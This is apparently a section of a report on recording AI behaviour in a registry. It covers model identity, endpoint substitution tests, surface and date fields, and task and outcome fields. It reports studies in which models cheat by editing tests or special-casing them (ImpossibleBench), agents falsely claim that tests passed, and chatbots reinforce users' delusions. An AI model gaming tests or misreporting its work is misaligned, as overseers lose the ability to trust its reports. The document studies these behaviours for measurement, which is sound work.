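The name a provider reports may not identify the model that ran. The provider's software may just repeat the requested name, or the provider may change the model without changing either name. TRACE can partly protect planned tests against this by running the trials in random order. An unannounced change partway through then affects all the conditions about equally, instead of making the later ones look different.

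### Matching names to models

Because contributors spell model names inconsistently, a registry has to decide which names to group together. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) does this for results from Every Eval Ever and other sources. Its software maps strings such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" to stable identifiers and keeps a running list of known aliases.

A single identifier for all three strings would be too coarse for a behaviour registry, because only "gpt-4-0613" names a snapshot. Matching each string at two levels is safer.

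| Original string | Model line | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | gpt-4 | gpt-4-0613 |
| gpt-4 | gpt-4 | unknown, unless the reported name settles it |
| OpenAI GPT-4 | gpt-4 | unknown |

The original string stays in the record, along with the date of the match and the person or rule that made it. If the match turns out to be wrong, a curator can undo it without guessing what the contributor wrote.

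Wrongly merging the records of two snapshots produces a rate that describes neither. Suppose an older snapshot makes false test claims in 2 of 200 sessions and a newer one in 18 of 200. The merged rate is 20 of 400, or 5%, although the separate rates are 1% and 9%. If users gradually move to the newer snapshot, the merged rate will rise from month to month even though neither snapshot changes.

Recording one agent as two divides the evidence about it. Six false claims in 400 sessions could appear as three in 200 for each entry, and a reader who ignores rates based on fewer than 300 sessions would discard both. Inconsistent spelling can cause such splits, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Every Eval Ever. Router catalogues can too, because according to Bruckner they commonly list the same weights separately as a rolling alias, a dated snapshot and a free tier.

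Published findings can depend on how results are matched to models. Reuel and colleagues report that for 98.2% of the model-test pairs in their data, only one party had published a result. Missed matches raise this figure, because two organisations' results for one model then look like single results for two models. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Wrongly merging two models can raise this second figure, because their different scores then look like a disagreement about one model.

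Two very different names may also refer to the same weights. Writer, a software company, markets Palmyra X5 as its own model. Bruckner found that Palmyra's answers were about as close to those of an open-weight Qwen model as two samples from one model usually are. Similar answers suggest shared weights but do not prove that the weights are shared, so a curator should not merge the names. A signed assessment that links them lets readers count the two names together or separately.

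### Testing what an endpoint serves

Providers can save money by serving a cheaper model than the one they name. If a registry has many records from one provider, its maintainers may therefore want to test the provider's *endpoint*, the address at which it serves the model. The usual test compares the endpoint's replies with those from a trusted reference, which can be a copy on the tester's own machine if the model is open-weight and is normally the developer's API if it is closed.

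#### The two-sample test

*Model Equality Testing*, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), set the pattern for later work. The test has four steps:

1. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and the reference and collects several replies to each.
2. For any two replies to the same prompt, the tester measures similarity as the share of positions at which the texts agree.
3. The tester averages the similarity within the endpoint's replies (E), within the reference's replies (R) and between the two groups (B), and calculates E + R − 2B.
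4. The tester finds out how large this number gets by chance, for instance by shuffling the replies between the groups many times. If the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the two sources differ.

If both groups come from the same model in the same configuration, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If replies agree at 80% of positions within each group but only 50% between groups, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Bruckner reports that Gao and colleagues found such differences at 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models.

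The test works best with particular kinds of prompt. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) object in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that a dishonest provider could recognise these prompts and send them to the genuine model.

#### The rank-based test

Zhu and colleagues' own test needs only one reply per prompt from the endpoint, and the prompts can be ordinary users' questions. For each prompt, the tester also generates many replies, say 100, from a local copy of the model.

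The tester then scores every reply using the local model, which ranks all possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) by likelihood at each point in the reply. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the reply's tokens. A high score means the reply contains many tokens the local model ranks as unlikely.

Next, the tester finds where the endpoint's reply falls among the local ones:

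r = (local replies with a lower score + U × local replies with the same score) / all local replies

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 62 of 100 local replies score lower, four tie and U is 0.5, then r is 0.64. When the endpoint serves the same model in the same way, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A different model tends to produce tokens that the local model ranks lower, so its values of r cluster near 1.

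Finally, the tester sorts the values for all n prompts from smallest to largest and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

The term in brackets compares the i-th sorted value with where it would fall if the values were spread evenly. The tester concludes that the models differ if a statistic this large would occur less than 5% of the time with identical models. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the test caught substitutes more often than the two-sample test did with the same number of requests. But it requires the weights, so testers cannot use it to check a closed model.

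#### Tests that need only text

Bruckner's test works for closed models because it relies on models being bad at choosing at random, each in a different way. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly said 47. Bruckner put ten such questions to 165 models in four languages and compared how often each answer came up.

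A tester using this method must choose a threshold for how much two sets of answers can differ before they count as coming from different models. At the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common, each occurs 7.3% of the time. Both rates rise to 10.6% when the tester uses only eight of the 40 combinations of question and language, or about 120 very short replies.

These rates are less reassuring when most endpoints serve the advertised model. If a registry checked 1,000 endpoints and 50 of them served a substitute, it would flag about 46 of the 50, but also about 69 of the others, so most of the flags would be false alarms. The 7.3% false-alarm rate also comes from comparing two halves of the same collection of replies. Genuine sets of answers looked closer to the reference than false ones in 97.1% of such comparisons, but in only 88.0% when the reference came from a different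 provider.

A dishonest provider may replace only some of the replies, which is harder to detect. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random digits or strings and train a classifier to spot replies that look unusual for the named model. They can then estimate what share of the replies came from a known substitute:

share replaced = (f − a) / (q − a)

Here f, a and q are the proportions of unusual replies from the endpoint, the genuine model and the substitute, respectively. If the endpoint gives 20% unusual replies, the genuine model 2% and the substitute 62%, the estimate is 0.18/0.60, or 30%.

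With 80 requests and 30% of replies replaced, the test raised an alarm 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models because they were too hard to tell apart, often because the two models were closely related. A provider that wants a substitution to go unnoticed might well choose a closely related model, so the detection rate is probably lower in the cases that matter most.

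### When honest providers fail the test

All these error rates depend on what counts as honest service. Providers set their own temperature, add instructions, discourage repetition or turn reasoning off, and each choice changes the output without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues compared providers of the same open-weight model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart, which they attributed to differences in precision and low-level software. If nearly every pair of providers differs, a detectable difference is weak evidence of dishonesty.

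*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem for coding agents by applying six published tests to the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B in nine ordinary configurations. With reasoning switched off, the two-sample test, the rank-based test and Zhang and colleagues' test each rejected the honest service every time. A low published false-alarm rate therefore holds only for honest configurations like those in which it was measured.

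Collecting more data does not reduce these false alarms. Lu and colleagues also compared honest services with a single reference configuration using their own measurements of how agents work. When they quadrupled the amount of testing, the average false-alarm rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0%, because a larger sample makes any real difference easier to detect, including a harmless one.

One remedy is to compare the endpoint with many configurations that an honest provider might use. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) generates replies from the claimed model under 16 to 19 such configurations and sets the alarm threshold so that each triggers a false alarm at most 5% of the time. A different temperature or an added instruction tends to shift all the replies together, while partial substitution adds a few odd ones. The test therefore measures how improbable each reply is under the claimed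 model, adjusts one temperature value so that the replies as a group look typical, and counts those that still stand out.

On 26 ordinary endpoints, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% of replies replaced, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It performed poorly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, with detection falling to 33% in one setting with short replies and to zero in one with long replies. However, adapted versions of the two-sample and rank-based tests detected none of the 10% substitutions once the researchers had calibrated them on the same honest configurations.

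The result depends on a complete list of honest configurations. When Mei and colleagues left out the settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of trials.

Lu and colleagues treat the list of permitted configurations as part of the provider's claim. They draw up the list from public documentation, and their test rejects the claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. The evidence includes how the agent works through coding tasks and how it answers separate questions. The method met their standard for false alarms in all 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks. At a threshold that flags 1% of honest services, it caught 97.0% of substitutes on average. Most of the substitutes it missed blended the claimed model with a closely related one.

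Reaching this accuracy is expensive because somebody has to run the genuine model on coding tasks in every permitted configuration. For each endpoint, Mei and colleagues' test costs under 16 US cents in API fees and takes a few minutes of computing, so a small registry could afford to repeat it monthly for its most common open-weight hosts.

A registry also doesn't have to prove that a provider committed fraud. If host-e honestly serves the right model with reasoning switched off, and the agent makes more false claims about tests as a result, readers should still know. The curator can record "output differs from the reference" as an assessment, with the method, reference and date, and avoid the word "substituted". A pass also needs careful wording, because a host that replaces one reply in ten may pass the comparison with the reference, and the reply about the failing tests could have been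 one of those it replaced.

### How the identity was established

One more field should state how anyone knows which model produced the behaviour.

| Value | Basis | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| stated | a user, product or paper names the model | the person may be mistaken, or the product may have switched models |
| reported by the endpoint | a model name came back with the reply | the provider's software may only repeat the request |
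| tested | somebody compared the endpoint with a trusted reference | the test may miss a close relative or a partial substitution |
| known from the weights | the observer ran a file and recorded its hash | the file may be a poor conversion, or the software may mishandle it |

Files with different hashes can have the same weights. Patodiya rebuilt five of the failing Ollama files from the original weights and found that the weights matched exactly when the comparison ignored metadata and the order of the contents.

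In the closed version of the invented case, the value is "stated", because the programmer picked model-a from a menu and the editor showed nothing more. That is enough to include the session in a broad comparison of developers' models, but not to attribute the behaviour to a particular snapshot. In the open-weight version, the endpoint returned a name, so the value starts as "reported by the endpoint". A curator could improve on this by setting the router to send every request to host-e and testing it. The registry should then add "tested" with the date and keep the earlier value, since a test in October cannot show what host-e was serving on 14 September.

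## Recording the surface and the date

The surface shapes a model's answer, so a curator needs to know more than which model responded. In the invented case, the coding agent added its own instructions to the programmer's sentence, gave the model a set of tools, and selected which parts of the session the model could see. A direct API request to model-a would have skipped these steps. The agent's maker can also change any of them overnight without changing the model's name. A registry therefore has to record the surface in several dated fields.

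### What lies between the user and the model

Neumann and Singh, in *Caught in the Cascade*, call these parts the "middle layers" and argue that audits miss them because auditors look at either the bare model or the finished application. The table shows what an outside observer can find out about each layer. "Visible" means the observer can read the value, "controllable" means they can also set it, and "unknowable" means they can do neither.

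| Field | Chat app | Direct API request | Value in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (instructions that the product adds to the user's message) | unknowable, though unofficial copies circulate | controllable | withheld |
| Tools, such as web search or a command line | mostly controllable | controllable | read file, edit file, run command |
| Memory (stored notes about the user or earlier chats) | partly controllable | controllable | not recorded |
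| Filters that block or alter messages | unknowable | mostly unknowable | withheld |
| Routing of each request to a model version or server | unknowable | unknowable | withheld |
| Account tier | visible | visible | company plan |
| App or agent software, with version number | sometimes visible | not applicable | editor-agent-c 5.2 |

For an unknowable layer the right entry is usually "withheld", not "unknown".

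Two APIs for the same model can also differ. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. They also found no provider that discloses in its API replies how it routed the request.

Memory makes a session especially hard for other people to repeat. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which 15 volunteers filled in psychological questionnaires and then had their usual chat apps do the same. The apps' answers partly correlated with their users' answers, but 15 people are too few to establish that the apps had adapted to them.

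### How much the surface changes the result

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough comparison for current models in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They put identical questions to seven systems through the chat app's website and the closest matching API, running each question five times on each surface. The questions came from nine benchmarks. Six covered general knowledge and reasoning, and the others covered social bias, specialist facts and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

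The researchers asked every app question in a new chat with memory switched off. They also switched off the tools in ChatGPT and Claude. They couldn't switch off web search in Gemini, so they began each Gemini prompt with a request not to use it. Their software waited until all sessions were ready and then submitted the question to all of them within seconds, so an update between submissions is unlikely to explain any difference.

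On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). Test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong, was 2.1 points higher (96.9% against 94.8%).

| System | Accuracy gap (API minus app, points) | Agreement gap (points) | Benchmark with the largest accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 5.6 | WinoGrande, 19.0 |
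| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 1.1 | AITA, 19.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | AITA, 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 | AITA, 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 | AITA, 11.0 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 3.9 | TruthfulQA, 8.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 1.6 | AITA, 7.8 |

The gap between API and app results depended far more on the benchmark than on the system. It averaged 0.3 points on ARC, a set of school science questions, which could be due to chance, and 11.9 points on AITA, the sycophancy test. AITA uses pairs of posts in which somebody asks whether they behaved badly. The second post reverses the roles, and a model fails the pair if it takes the writer's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the app. A registry that listed the API result without recording the surface would show about half the app's failure rate.

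Models sometimes scored higher in the app. On the social-bias test, GPT 5.3 Instant got 93.9% in the app and 91.5% through the API, while GPT 5.4 Thinking got 90.8% in the app and 92.8% through the API, so the order of the two models reversed. Across the nine benchmarks, the correlation between the API and app rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.96 on specialist facts, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.07 on school mathematics, where every system scored above 93%. Rankings therefore carry over least well when models have similar scores.

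Wang and colleagues also argue that changing the surface can matter as much as changing the model version. With benchmarks weighted equally, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored an average of 5.0 points lower in the app than through the API, while GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 without reasoning differed by 4.5 points through the API. This comparison depends heavily on WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning on which GPT 5.4 Thinking fell from 94% through the API to 75% in the app. Without WinoGrande, the average difference would be 3.3 points between surfaces and about 4 between versions, so the version would matter slightly more.

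#### Trying to reproduce the app through the API

If the right settings could make an API behave like the app, registries could rely on cheap API tests and record those settings. Wang and colleagues tried this on five of the systems, using system prompts that circulate publicly. The prompts lowered the APIs' test-retest agreement from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the apps' 94.8%, but didn't close the accuracy gap. The paper gives the average gap as 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. The 45 gaps it lists individually average 3.8 and 4.2 points, but the gap persists in both sets of figures.

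Some prompts made the API's results match the app's much less closely. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible next sentence, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 91.3% in the app and 88.3% through the API, but adding the circulated prompt lowered the API score to 63.0%. The circulated text may be out of date or incomplete, or it may work only alongside layers that the API lacks. A curator who finds such a text online should therefore store it as an unconfirmed copy and leave the system prompt field at "withheld".

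Other settings had little effect. The researchers varied the temperature and a related sampling setting for four models on two benchmarks, and accuracy did not change significantly in any of the eight comparisons. Varying the amount of reasoning changed accuracy significantly in one of eight comparisons, by 2.2 points.

The study's main limitation is that the researchers could match apps to APIs only approximately. Providers don't reveal which version answers in the app, so part of the gap may come from a different model. For GPT 5.3 Instant, the API name was itself an alias, *gpt-5.3-chat-latest*. The gap may also be larger in ordinary use, since the researchers switched off memory and most tools, which are among the features that distinguish an app from an API.

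### Longer conversations

That study's questions were all single messages. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whole conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. Newer models have since replaced both, so the figures are useful for understanding surfaces but are weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves today.

The researchers started from 14 opening messages, most of them about conspiracy theories or signs of mania. They ran each one on both models in the app and through the API, which gave 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user, and research assistants copied its messages into the app by hand. Two human graders and GPT-5 marked each reply for four harmful behaviours and four protective ones, and rated every instance from 1 to 3. The table gives the average total per reply from the human graders, who agreed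 with each other only moderately.

| Behaviour | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, app | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| of which reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| of which referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app. ChatGPT-5 showed more protective behaviour through the API, and its harmful behaviour was about the same on both surfaces, given the margin of error. Someone who tested only the APIs would have concluded that harmful behaviour fell to less than a sixth of ChatGPT-4o's level with the newer model. In the app, where most people used ChatGPT, it fell to just under a third.

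OpenAI's documentation stated that the ChatGPT-5 endpoint "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT". Even with identical weights, the API and the app could have different system prompts, filters and tools. OpenAI had also announced that the app might pass sensitive conversations to another model, but Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that the API did this.

The difference between the surfaces also changed during the conversation. At first, ChatGPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated more through the API, but after about turn 15 it did so equally on both surfaces. An observation that quotes one reply from a long chat should therefore include the reply's turn number.

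### Changes behind a fixed name

Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with a run of the same 14 openers in mid-August. In August, the ChatGPT-5 endpoint showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. In October, the endpoint had the same name, *gpt-5-chat-latest*, but showed considerably more protective behaviour than harmful behaviour.

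Abraham and Bucknall call a change like this a silent update if it materially affects behaviour and the provider doesn't disclose it. They reviewed nine developers' public documentation. Seven offered both a chat app and an API, and none of those seven disclosed which dated snapshot the app was running. Eight of the nine published a changelog, but fewer than half documented changes in the behaviour of existing versions. So a curator can't treat a missing changelog entry as evidence that nothing changed.

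A provider can also openly change which model an alias points to. DeepSeek kept the name *deepseek-chat* through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The name alone could refer to any of the ten, so a curator needs the date of the session to look up the release.

Some changes affect only one surface. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports repeated tests of Grok 4 with a prompt about ethnonationalist pseudo-science, where higher scores meant stronger validation. Scores on the web ranged from 10 to 92 in October 2025. Two weeks later they all lay between 70 and 75, with no documented version change. The API averaged 24.8 both times, so somebody monitoring only the API would have seen no change.

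Coding agents have the same problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent, Claude Code, perform worse in spring 2026 but did not affect the API. The date of a session determines which of these changes applied to someone using Opus 4.6 with the default settings.

| Date of session | Changes in force |
|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | less reasoning by default |
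| 26 March to 7 April | less reasoning by default, and a fault that discarded earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour |
| 8 to 10 April | the fault only |
| 11 to 15 April | none |
| 16 to 20 April | a system prompt line limiting the length of messages |

A record labelled "Claude Code, Opus 4.6, spring 2026" could belong to any of these rows. The software's version number helps, since Anthropic fixed the fault in version 2.1.101. A curator would also need the time of each message to tell whether the fault affected a session, because it appeared only after the session had been idle for an hour.

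The last change is particularly relevant to the invented case. The added line limited the model's final response to 100 words unless the task needed more. An agent reports whether it ran the tests in its final response, so a limit like this could plausibly make such reports less complete. Anthropic didn't report measuring this effect, but one of its evaluations of the prompt showed a 3% drop in performance.

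Anthropic's own checks initially missed the problems, partly because, according to InfoQ (2026), its staff used different builds from the public. Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, examined 6,852 stored session files and found that the agent had moved from researching the code first to editing sooner. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but logs that users had kept did contain signs of a change. The build number belongs in the record of the developer's tests too.

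### Four date fields

A single date column can't handle these cases. A registry needs four fields.

| Field | Meaning | Value in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the behaviour | when the system acted, with time zone | 14 September 2026, 16:20 to 16:41 UTC |
| Time of recording | when the record entered the registry | 15 September 2026 |
| Collection window | first and last day of the batch to which the attempt belongs | not applicable |
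| Last known unchanged | latest check at which the configuration still matched its baseline | 8 September 2026 |

Analysts should calculate trends from the time of the behaviour, because a late upload would otherwise make old faults look new.

Each collection window should cover one model on one task, because a window for a whole study can hide long gaps. Wang and colleagues collected data from 6 March to 24 May 2026. Their HellaSwag results for Claude Haiku and the two GPT systems were all collected on 24 May, and those for the other four systems between 11 and 18 March. Comparing the app with the API is still sound for each system because the requests to both were simultaneous. But comparing Haiku with Sonnet means comparing results from May with results from March.

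Side experiments need dates too. When Wang and colleagues tested whether different accounts got different results, Claude Sonnet scored about 84% on the social-bias test in the app, compared with 93.1% in the main results. They don't date the account test or comment on the difference, so readers can't tell whether the product changed between the two runs.

The "last known unchanged" field depends on repeated checks. Suppose the registry tests the agent every Tuesday, and the results match the baseline on 1 and 8 September but not on 15 September. The change happened between 8 and 15 September, so the session of 14 September could belong to either version. The curator should also store the date of the first failed check, so that analysts can leave out sessions from that week or count them separately.

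### Telling a changed model from a changed test

Suppose an agent's false claims about tests rise from 1% of attempts in August to 4% in October, and the registry's maintainers reworded the task in September. The rise could come from the agent or from the new wording. To find out, the maintainers can rerun the August version of the task on the current agent. They should also run it on a reference that cannot change, such as an open-weight model on their own machine with the same weights file, software and settings as before.

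| August test on the current agent | August test on the reference | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| same result as in August | same result as in August | the new wording caused the rise |
| different result | same result as in August | the agent or its surface changed |
| different result | different result | something else in the test changed, such as the grader |

The maintainers can test the grader separately by having it mark the stored August replies again. If the marks change, the grader has changed.

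ChatGPT-4o served as a reference in Kirgis and colleagues' comparison. Both models were tested with the same simulated user and grader, and ChatGPT-4o's API results were about the same in August and October, so a change in the test is unlikely to explain the reversal in ChatGPT-5. The reference was imperfect because ChatGPT-4o also ran on OpenAI's servers under an alias, and so could itself have changed.

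Replies vary by chance, so a single different answer doesn't establish a change. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, automated the check in a program called Stability Monitor. It works as follows:

1. The program sends a fixed set of prompts to an endpoint many times, 800 short requests in all, and converts each reply into a list of numbers so that it can measure the distance between replies. The result is the baseline.
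2. Every few hours it repeats the same requests.
3. It compares the new replies with the baseline as the two-sample test does, shuffling included, but uses these distances instead of matching positions and adds up the results for all prompts.
4. It combines the evidence from all checks since the baseline. Once the evidence passes a threshold, the program logs a change event and makes the newest set the baseline.

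Combining the evidence prevents frequent false alarms. If the program checked hourly and raised an alarm whenever a result had less than a 5% probability of occurring by chance, an unchanged endpoint would set off about one alarm a day.

In tests on their own server, Leshin and colleagues changed the model, its version, the inference software or the numerical precision, and the program detected each change at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a small change of temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. The log may therefore show no change for most of a day or longer after a subtle one.

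A change event doesn't always mean a new model. When the program flagged a host called Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every check in November triggered an event, so a "last known unchanged" date would have been of little use there. General prompts may also miss a change in one specific behaviour, so a registry that tracks false claims about tests should also repeat a few coding tasks.

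These checks are much harder to run in chat apps. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the providers, and at that pace 800 requests would take 16 hours. A provider's terms may also forbid automated use of its website. Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through clauses about competing products that could be read as restricting it. For many apps, the correct value for this field will be "unknown".

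### A minimum record for a screenshot and for an agent run

The same form can record a screenshot and a fully logged run if it allows missing values. The screenshot in the table shows a chat app's claim to have run some code. The fully logged run is an agent run from Hagar's TRACE, which records far more than a commercial product shows.

| Field | Screenshot | Instrumented agent run |
|---|---|---|
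| Surface | chat app, web or phone if the layout shows it | agent software controlled by the researcher |
| Software version | unknown | exact release |
| Model | name on the screen, if any | name requested and name reported |
| System prompt | withheld | full text |
| Tools | unknown, unless the image shows one in use | definition of every tool and log of every call |
| Memory | unknown | stored notes, which ones the software selected, and the text the model received |
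| Account tier | unknown | account used for the API |
| Filters and routing | withheld | withheld |
| Time of the behaviour | earliest and latest possible date | start and end of the run |
| Time of recording | date the registry received the image | date the registry received the log |
| Collection window | not applicable | first and last run of the experiment |
| Last known unchanged | unknown | date of the last matching check, if anyone made one |

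The curator can record a date range for the screenshot. The behaviour must have happened between the day the provider released the model named on the screen and the day somebody posted the image. If those dates are three weeks apart, the record may still be useful for a comparison by month. The curator should also ask the person who posted the image which app and plan it came from, and whether memory was on.

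Files on the computer can affect the agent run without appearing in the record. Pi, the agent software on which TRACE runs, normally loads any project instructions and extensions it finds there. Hagar switched this off, kept Pi at one release, and had TRACE log whatever each session did load. In the invented case, a forgotten file in the project folder might have contained an instruction to skip slow tests. Registry maintainers who accept logs from programmers' own machines should ask for a list of such files. The surface field should also list Pi, because a run in Pi doesn't show how the same model behaves inside Claude Code.

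## Describing tasks and outcomes so that models can be compared

To make models comparable, a curator has to record what each system had to do and how the result was measured, as well as the model, provider, surface and date. Suppose a registry lists a 1% rate of false test claims for model-a and 4% for model-b. If model-a repaired one-line bugs while model-b rebuilt whole modules under a five-minute limit, the difference may come from the work rather than the models.

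### The task fields

| Field | What it tells a reader | Value in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and version | whether two attempts had the same task | task-12, version 1 |
| Exact prompt, or its hash | whether the wording was the same | "Repair the date function, then run the tests" |
| Starting state | what the system had to work with | hash of the project's files; test software present |
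| Number of turns | how often the user could correct or push the system | one user message |
| Tools | what the system was able to do | read file, edit file, run command |
| Agent software | which program selected the context and handled errors | editor-agent-c 5.2 |
| Limits on time and tokens | whether the system had to stop early | time not recorded, tokens withheld |
| Status of the behaviour | whether the task invited it, merely made it possible or forbade it | possible |

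The configuration record already lists the tools and the agent software. In a planned test, the task record should list them too, because the tester chose them as conditions and anyone repeating the test will need to use the same ones.

The exact prompt is more useful than its hash, because different hashes don't show whether two prompts differ by a space or by an instruction. But two laboratories can compare hashes to confirm that they used the same wording without publishing it, which helps with test questions that developers should not train on.

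Agent software can matter more than the choice of model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected examples from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% when run in the same agent software. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six, scored 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points and about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six. On a smaller test, the older model o4-mini scored nearly 48 points higher in one agent program than in another. The researchers gathered these cases to support their argument, so the cases don't show how large the effect usually is.

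### Invited, possible or forbidden

The last field in the table is the one existing formats most often lack, and what it records can greatly change a rate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model could then pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer.

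The researchers compared four prompts, all of which told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest asked it to follow the specification and pass all tests, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest. For o3, another OpenAI model, it fell from over 85% to 33%. On the unaltered tasks, the wording made no significant difference to the models' success, so someone who looked only at success rates could have treated the four prompts as interchangeable.

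The actions a task allows also affect how often models cheat. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating almost disappeared. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on the harder set of tasks. On the same set, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 50%. But when the models could stop and ask for a human, GPT-5's rate fell to 9%, while Claude's changed much less, so the order of the two probably reversed. Newer models have replaced all of these, but comparisons of current models would have the same problem if a registry omitted the wording or the option to stop.

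A curator can assign the status as follows:

- *Invited* means that the task asks for the behaviour, rewards it or cannot succeed without it. The loosest prompt belongs here, because no honest solution could pass all the tests.
- *Possible* means that the behaviour could occur, but nothing in the task asks for it or rules it out.
- *Forbidden* means that an instruction rules it out, as the strictest prompt did.

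The status applies to one behaviour in one task, so a task needs a separate entry for each behaviour the registry tracks. In the invented case, the status is "possible" because the programmer asked for a test run but didn't say how to report it. If the programmer had added "tell me if you can't run them", the status would be "forbidden". The curator should also note that the status is based only on the visible prompt.

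### The outcome fields

One attempt can have several outcomes. The invented case needs at least two, one for the quality of the repair and one for whether the final message is true.

| Field | Repair | Claim about tests |
|---|---|---|
| Measure, with version | failing tests after the session, rule 1 | message states that tests passed and log contains no test command, rule 1 |
| Value | 2 | yes |
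| Type | count | yes or no |
| Range | 0 to 48 | no, yes |
| Direction | lower is better | "no" is better |
| Measured by | colleague's test run | reviewer-4, from the log |
| Status of the attempt | finished | finished |

Type, range and direction come from Every Eval Ever, which also has a type for ordered levels such as low, medium and high. Contributors enter these as 1, 2 and 3 and list the name of each level. Without the names, a later reader could mistake a 3 for a measured quantity and average it.

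A registry should record the status of each attempt with fixed codes that distinguish refusals, timeouts and API errors. Every Eval Ever puts all three into one optional text field.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| finished | the system ended the attempt itself and gave a final answer |
| refused | the system declined the task |
| error | the software or the connection failed |
| timeout | the attempt reached its limit on time or tokens |
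| no attempt | the tester planned the attempt but never started it |

These status codes determine the denominator of a rate. Suppose model-a finishes 390 of 400 planned attempts and model-b finishes only 200 of 400, often because it runs out of time. Each makes six false claims about tests in its final messages. Both models have a rate of 1.5% per planned attempt, but per finished attempt the rate is 1.5% for model-a and 3.0% for model-b. Model-b reached its final message less often, so it had fewer chances to misreport anything, and a registry without status codes would make it look as honest as model-a.

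Keeping the raw reply makes the codes easier to check. OpenEval stores the reason each reply ended, so a reader can tell a short summary from one cut off at the token limit. The testing software in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, saves the full reply, the extracted answer and the share of invalid replies. A reader can then separate wrong answers from correct ones in an unexpected format.

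#### When the evidence does not settle the outcome

An attempt can finish and still leave the outcome of interest undecided. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by agents, records separately whether the run was valid, whether a tool failed, whether the agent made an ordinary error and whether the evidence is sufficient for a verdict. In one example, the agent left faulty code unchanged but reported that all tests passed. The visible tests did not cover the fault, and a hidden test failed. The record marks the agent's claims about tests and readiness for release as untrue, but marks its claim that the workspace had no code changes as true.

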